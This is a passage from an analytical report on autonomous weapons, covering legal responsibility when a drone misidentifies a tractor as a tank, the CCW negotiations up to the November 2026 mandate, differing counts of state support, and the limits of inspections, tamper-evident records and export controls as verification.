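The table gives the likely legal position if a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and kills the driver. Courts have not tested this position.

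| What investigators find | Criminal guilt | State's duty to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The commander knew the drones would almost certainly hit farm vehicles | Probably the commander | Yes |
| The commander ignored a smaller known risk | Uncertain, because taking a risk may not be enough | Yes, if the commander neglected feasible precautions |
| An operator recognised the tractor in time but let the attack continue | Probably the operator | Yes |
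| An operator ordered the drone to turn away, but its flight controller failed | Probably nobody, unless someone knew of the fault | Depends on whether the army tested the controller properly |
| The developers hid the fault from the army | Possibly the developers, under national law | Arguable, because the army reviewed and chose the weapon |
| Everyone took reasonable care | Nobody | Uncertain, because a reasonable mistake may not break the law |

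If the drone correctly hit a tank but killed a family in a passing car, investigators would look mainly at proportionality and precaution. They would ask whether anyone saw the car or should have expected traffic there. The deaths alone would not prove that the attack was illegal.

### What an investigator would need

Investigators could not tell these cases apart without good records. For the attack on the tractor, they would need:

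- the commander's order, including its limits and any instructions for targets that move
- the intelligence the commander saw, and how old it was
- the drone's sensor data and what its software detected
- every command sent to the drone, including any that failed to arrive, and what the operator could see
- the exact versions of the recognition software and flight controller, with their test results and legal reviews

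The exact version matters because a version retrained the next day might identify the tractor correctly. With the original software and images, investigators could rerun the software and change one detail at a time, for example by removing the tractor's front loader from the picture. If the software then no longer classified the tractor as a tank, they would have good evidence of what caused the mistake, even if nobody could fully explain the neural network. Scharf and Bazzy call such internal records "an objective account" of how a system operated, but a record of the software's output does not by itself explain that output.

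As with the records that the Senate proposed, jamming could prevent investigators from getting the drone's last images. But the order, the software and the test results remain on the ground, so jamming does not excuse an army that cannot produce them.

Armies could close much of the gap in responsibility through better practice, without a treaty. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021) argues that autonomous weapons should be designed so that commanders can understand their limits, restrict where and when they operate, and investigate unexpected behaviour. An army could also make one named officer responsible for each mission, and require every order to specify what the drones must do if their targets move.

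Practice alone does not give victims a right to see the records or receive compensation. New law could require states to pay for civilian deaths caused by an autonomous weapon's mistake, without proof that anyone was at fault. It could also establish clearly that ignoring a serious known risk to civilians is a war crime, though there is no good reason to limit that rule to autonomous weapons. The compensation rule would probably help families more, because they would not have to wait for a court to find a culprit. It would also give armies a financial reason to test whether their software can distinguish civilian vehicles, such as tractors, from military targets.

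## Whether states can agree on rules and check compliance

Any new international rule on autonomous weapons, whether a ban or a duty to compensate victims, requires agreement among states. They have mostly sought it under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which has 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can stop a decision. States add protocols to the convention for particular kinds of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers had 111 parties in May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report on the latest talks.

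### From the first meetings to an agreed text

The parties agreed in November 2013 to start discussing autonomous weapons, and experts met informally in each of the next three years. In December 2016 a review conference set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts and gave it ten days of meetings for its first year (Stop Killer Robots, 2017).

The group soon divided over whether new rules should be binding. In 2021 the United States rejected a binding agreement and proposed a voluntary code of conduct, according to *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). Two years later, 14 states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, submitted a draft protocol, listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*.

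In November 2023 the parties all agreed that the group would write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument is any written agreement, so states could work on the contents without deciding whether it would be binding.

The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, drafted a text and revised it over 30 days of formal meetings. The group adopted it by consensus on 4 September 2026. The text's description of a lethal autonomous weapon system is close to the US definition. Under the text, states should keep these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit their targets, area and time of operation, and be able to stop them where feasible. States should also take measures against biased data and automation bias.

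Before the adoption, in den Bosch explained how the group understood its description. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, he said that whether a system fits the description depends on what it can do, whatever its designers intended. A munition that can choose its own targets would therefore seem to count as an autonomous weapon even when an operator approves each attack. He also said that people have selected a "specific group of targets" only if they determined the group themselves, for example by identifying one formation. As in the US directive, choosing a whole class of targets is not enough. His statement does not settle whether tanks that have scattered are still the formation the commander identified.

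Delegations did not dispute learned flight control. Turkey stated for the record that it understood the text to allow a weapon to navigate by itself within limits that a person has authorised, and no delegation objected before the meeting ended.

States made concessions to reach consensus. At a preparatory meeting the following week, transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Brazil complained that the final text had lost all references to predictability, reliability and traceability, and that it did not recognise the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate or limit. Austria said a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

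In den Bosch removed a paragraph containing the word "shall" from the draft because some delegations considered it treaty language. He chose not to change the word to "should" because this might weaken obligations that states already have, as he explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026).

France and the United States said the group had not settled how states should review modified weapons. The text therefore leaves open when a retrained controller or recognition program needs a new legal review.

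### The November 2026 mandate

The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. It ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The parties endorsed the September text and gave the expert group two years to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument. They did not decide whether it will be legally binding. In its report to the parties' 2028 meeting, the group must recommend whether it should be.

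The group will meet for ten days a year. In 2027 it meets from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September.

The conference president, Julien Thöni, said some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). The new mandate goes further than the old one because the group must now write the instrument itself instead of a list of elements, but it brings states no closer to deciding whether the rules will be binding. In 2023, the UN secretary-general and the president of the Red Cross called for a ban by 2026, two years before the new mandate ends.

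The table compares the result with the main proposals, as 日本時事新聞 describes them.

| Proposal | What the group would write | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
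| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal force | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The group will have 20 days over two years, fewer than the seven states wanted for 2027 alone.

### Who wanted what

The seven states were Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They wanted to negotiate a binding protocol within a year and settle the remaining disagreements during the talks. In September Austria had warned that without common rules, "a myriad of national approaches" could undermine international law.

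The United States proposed a five-year process that would report to the next review conference in 2031. It argued that states can revise a non-binding document as technology changes, and can apply it without waiting for parliaments to ratify it. It also said nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about revision has some force, since software changes faster than treaties. But a treaty could fix the main prohibitions and leave technical standards to a document that is easier to revise. Switzerland said in September it was open to combining binding and non-binding parts.

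Russia said in September that it saw no convincing reason for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Jurist reports that Russia also raised procedural objections at the conference. The Guardian's account, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, attributes the collapse of the treaty mandate to Russia, while Jurist and CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also name the United States. The conference's final document does not name the states that objected, but it records that the parties could not agree on an agenda or rules of procedure for their own meeting.

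Britain, France and Germany took a middle position. In September France said it could support a mandate to negotiate but would work towards one that everybody accepted. Germany wanted a "meaningful instrument" and Britain wanted an approach with broad support, but neither said the result had to be binding. Seeking wide agreement keeps the United States and Russia in the talks, but lets them decide how fast the talks move. China asked for a "mutually acceptable" mandate but did not say what it should contain.

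The expert group must also adopt its 2028 report by consensus, so the United States or Russia can block a recommendation for a binding protocol. Austria could block a weak voluntary text, but the talks would then produce no agreed text.

### Why counts of supporters differ

The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote, but they do not bind states. It adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 with 152 votes in favour, and a second a year later with 166. In Resolution 80/57, from 2025, the Assembly asked CCW parties to complete their text "with a view to future negotiations".

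On 29 October 2026 the Assembly's disarmament committee approved a draft calling on the parties to move to negotiations. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

Other counts of support are much lower because they measure different things:

| States | What they did |
|---|---|
| 163 | Voted for the October 2026 resolution |
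| 130 | Backed a binding instrument, by the campaign's count in August 2026 |
| 98 | Supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, midway through the November conference |
| Over 70 | Had said by August that they were ready to negotiate from the expert group's text |
| 7 | Jointly proposed negotiating a protocol within a year |

The middle three figures come from Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty. The October figure covers all 193 UN members, so at least 35 of the 163 supporters are not parties to the CCW. Voting for the resolution did not commit a state to a binding instrument. Of the states ready to negotiate in August, 66 were CCW parties, just over half of the convention's membership.

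SIPRI (2025) argues that states' positions on a treaty are more varied than the simple choice for or against one that the public debate suggests. Singapore, for example, told the September meeting that many would consider a binding agreement the "gold standard", but that a premature one without the most capable states would hardly be effective.

The votes are good evidence that most governments want negotiations, but little evidence of whether the CCW can produce a treaty, because one determined opponent can block it.

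### What the United States and China said

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further, saying the leaders had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks included this agreement (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...*).

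A written statement would have mattered because "involved" could mean anything from approving each attack to launching a munition that chooses its own targets. In 2024, by contrast, the White House published President Biden's agreement with Xi that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covered a much narrower subject, but other governments could read its terms.

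After a summit in September 2026, the United States also announced a channel with China for discussing AI incidents. This could be useful even without agreed rules. If an American munition struck a Chinese ship by mistake, a quick explanation might prevent retaliation, provided Beijing believed it.

### Two identical drones

Autonomy is much harder to inspect than missile launchers, which inspectors can count and a country cannot quickly build. Two munitions may differ only in the software setting that makes one of them wait for human approval before attacking, and an update sent after the inspection can change that setting.

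Suppose an army has 1,000 munitions and has secretly installed software on 50 of them that removes the need for approval. Inspectors choose 60 at random. The chance that they pick at least one of the 50 is

1 − (950/1000 × 949/999 × … × 891/941) ≈ 96%

That would be a strong check if the army could not change the software. But with a day's notice, the army can reinstall the permitted version on all 50 and put the forbidden one back when the inspectors leave. Even inspecting every munition would not reveal the switch.

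Inspectors would also need to know what the software does. Turkey stated in September that nothing in the expert group's text should require states to share source code or training data. Such secrecy makes verification harder, but governments have a reasonable military motive for it, because an enemy who knew how a munition recognises its targets could design better decoys.

One partial solution is for a trusted laboratory to examine the software and calculate its digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors could then compare this fingerprint with a munition's without reading the software. They would still have to trust the munition's computer to correctly report the fingerprint of the program it runs, and the original fingerprint would be valid only until the next update.

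Inspecting the hardware would reveal some violations. If a treaty required operators to be able to stop a weapon, a munition without a radio receiver would break it. But finding a receiver would not prove that the munition waits for approval.

### What each kind of check could detect

| Check | What it could detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Missing radio links, and forbidden software installed on that day | Software changed before or after the visit |
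| Tamper-evident records | Approvals that someone altered or deleted afterwards | False entries, and attacks that nobody recorded |
| Incident reports | Repeated mistakes with the same weapon | Attacks that succeed, and mistakes that nobody admits |
| Export controls | Shipments of complete weapons and important parts | Home production, and software sent after delivery |

Tamper-evident records link each entry to the one before it. When an operator approves an attack, the control station records the time, the target and the previous entry's fingerprint, then calculates a new fingerprint, a short code derived from all three. If someone later changes an entry, its fingerprint and every one after it change too. An army could send the latest fingerprint to a neutral body each evening without revealing anything about the attacks. If investigators later obtained the records, they could compare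 them with those fingerprints to check that nobody had rewritten them.

Approval records would be valuable after a disputed strike. If a munition hit a truck at 14:05 and the records contained no approval, investigators would have good evidence that nobody gave one, as long as the army recorded approvals reliably. But the software could create an approval automatically, or an operator could approve 30 targets in a minute. The records would then be complete without showing that a person had considered each attack.

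In September the United States suggested that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law to these weapons. This could spread good practice, but a state has little reason to report incidents in which it broke the rules. Reports from victims and journalists are more independent, but wreckage usually identifies the model of a weapon, not whether a person or software chose its target. This is why the dispute over the Kargu-2 in Libya has lasted for years.

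Export controls suit loitering munitions better than software, because an airframe with a warhead has to cross a border. A government could refuse to license models with an autonomous mode. It could also require munitions to accept only updates digitally signed by the manufacturer, so that a buyer could not easily remove the approval step, though the manufacturer could still remove it for a favoured customer. Armenia regretted that the September text did not mention transfers or the risk of weapons reaching someone other than the intended buyer.

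None of these checks could reliably detect a forbidden mode that an army prepares in peacetime and saves for a war. They would be better at detecting repeated use, because a state would have to falsify more records and silence more witnesses each time. Records are the most promising of the four because they cover who approved the attack, but they are also the least likely to reach outsiders because they contain military secrets.

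A treaty can be worth having without strong verification. The landmine treaty has no permanent inspectorate, but its members report on their stockpiles every year and campaigners look for violations. A photograph of a newly laid anti-personnel mine is evidence that somebody broke the ban. A video of a munition hitting a truck is much weaker evidence, because it doesn't show whether an operator approved the strike, which might have made it permissible.

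### A treaty outside the CCW

States have negotiated weapons treaties outside the CCW before, when consensus within it failed. In 1996 its parties tightened the rules on landmines but did not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban, and 122 signed the resulting treaty in December 1997. Ten years later Norway started a similar process for cluster munitions, and states adopted that treaty in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty.

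States could also adopt a treaty through the General Assembly. When Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty in 2013, the Assembly adopted it by a vote within days. The 163 states that voted in October would be more than enough to adopt a treaty on autonomous weapons the same way.

Not all states would want to move the talks elsewhere. In September South Africa called for a mandate to negotiate but cautioned against this, because separate processes might deepen divisions. Russia called such a move counterproductive. Panama doubted whether it was worth keeping an expert group that only repeats old discussions, and suggested looking at Article 8 of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That article lets a majority of the parties call for a conference on a new protocol, but adopting one would probably still require consensus.

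A treaty without the main producers would not cover many of today's weapons. Israel and the United States, which both voted against the October resolution, make 12 of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts studied. Russia, which makes the Lancet-3, also voted against it. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2, told the expert group that the group's work should not lead to a binding instrument. The treaty would do little to change how drones are used in Ukraine, because Russia would not be bound and Ukraine would have a strong reason not to join.

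The earlier treaties affected some producers in countries that had not joined them. Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, stopped making them in 2016, citing falling orders and the political climate. A treaty on autonomous weapons could also reduce the number of buyers. Its members could refuse to buy munitions that select their own targets, to supply parts for them, or to let allies launch them from their territory. This might persuade a manufacturer to sell a version that always needs human approval to attack, especially since this may require only a software change.

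Stigma is weaker when a country feels threatened. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty. They decided that they might need landmines even though many armies had come to doubt their military value. Autonomous munitions are becoming more useful, so governments near a hostile power would probably find them harder to renounce than landmines.

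If states wait for the producers to agree, more armies will have bought munitions with an autonomous mode and trained their soldiers to use it by 2028. States could limit this by continuing the CCW talks while those that are ready negotiate a separate treaty. The treaty could begin by banning autonomous weapons that target people, because fewer armies depend on them than on weapons that target radars or missiles. The producers might never join, but their customers could cite the treaty when refusing to buy banned weapons.
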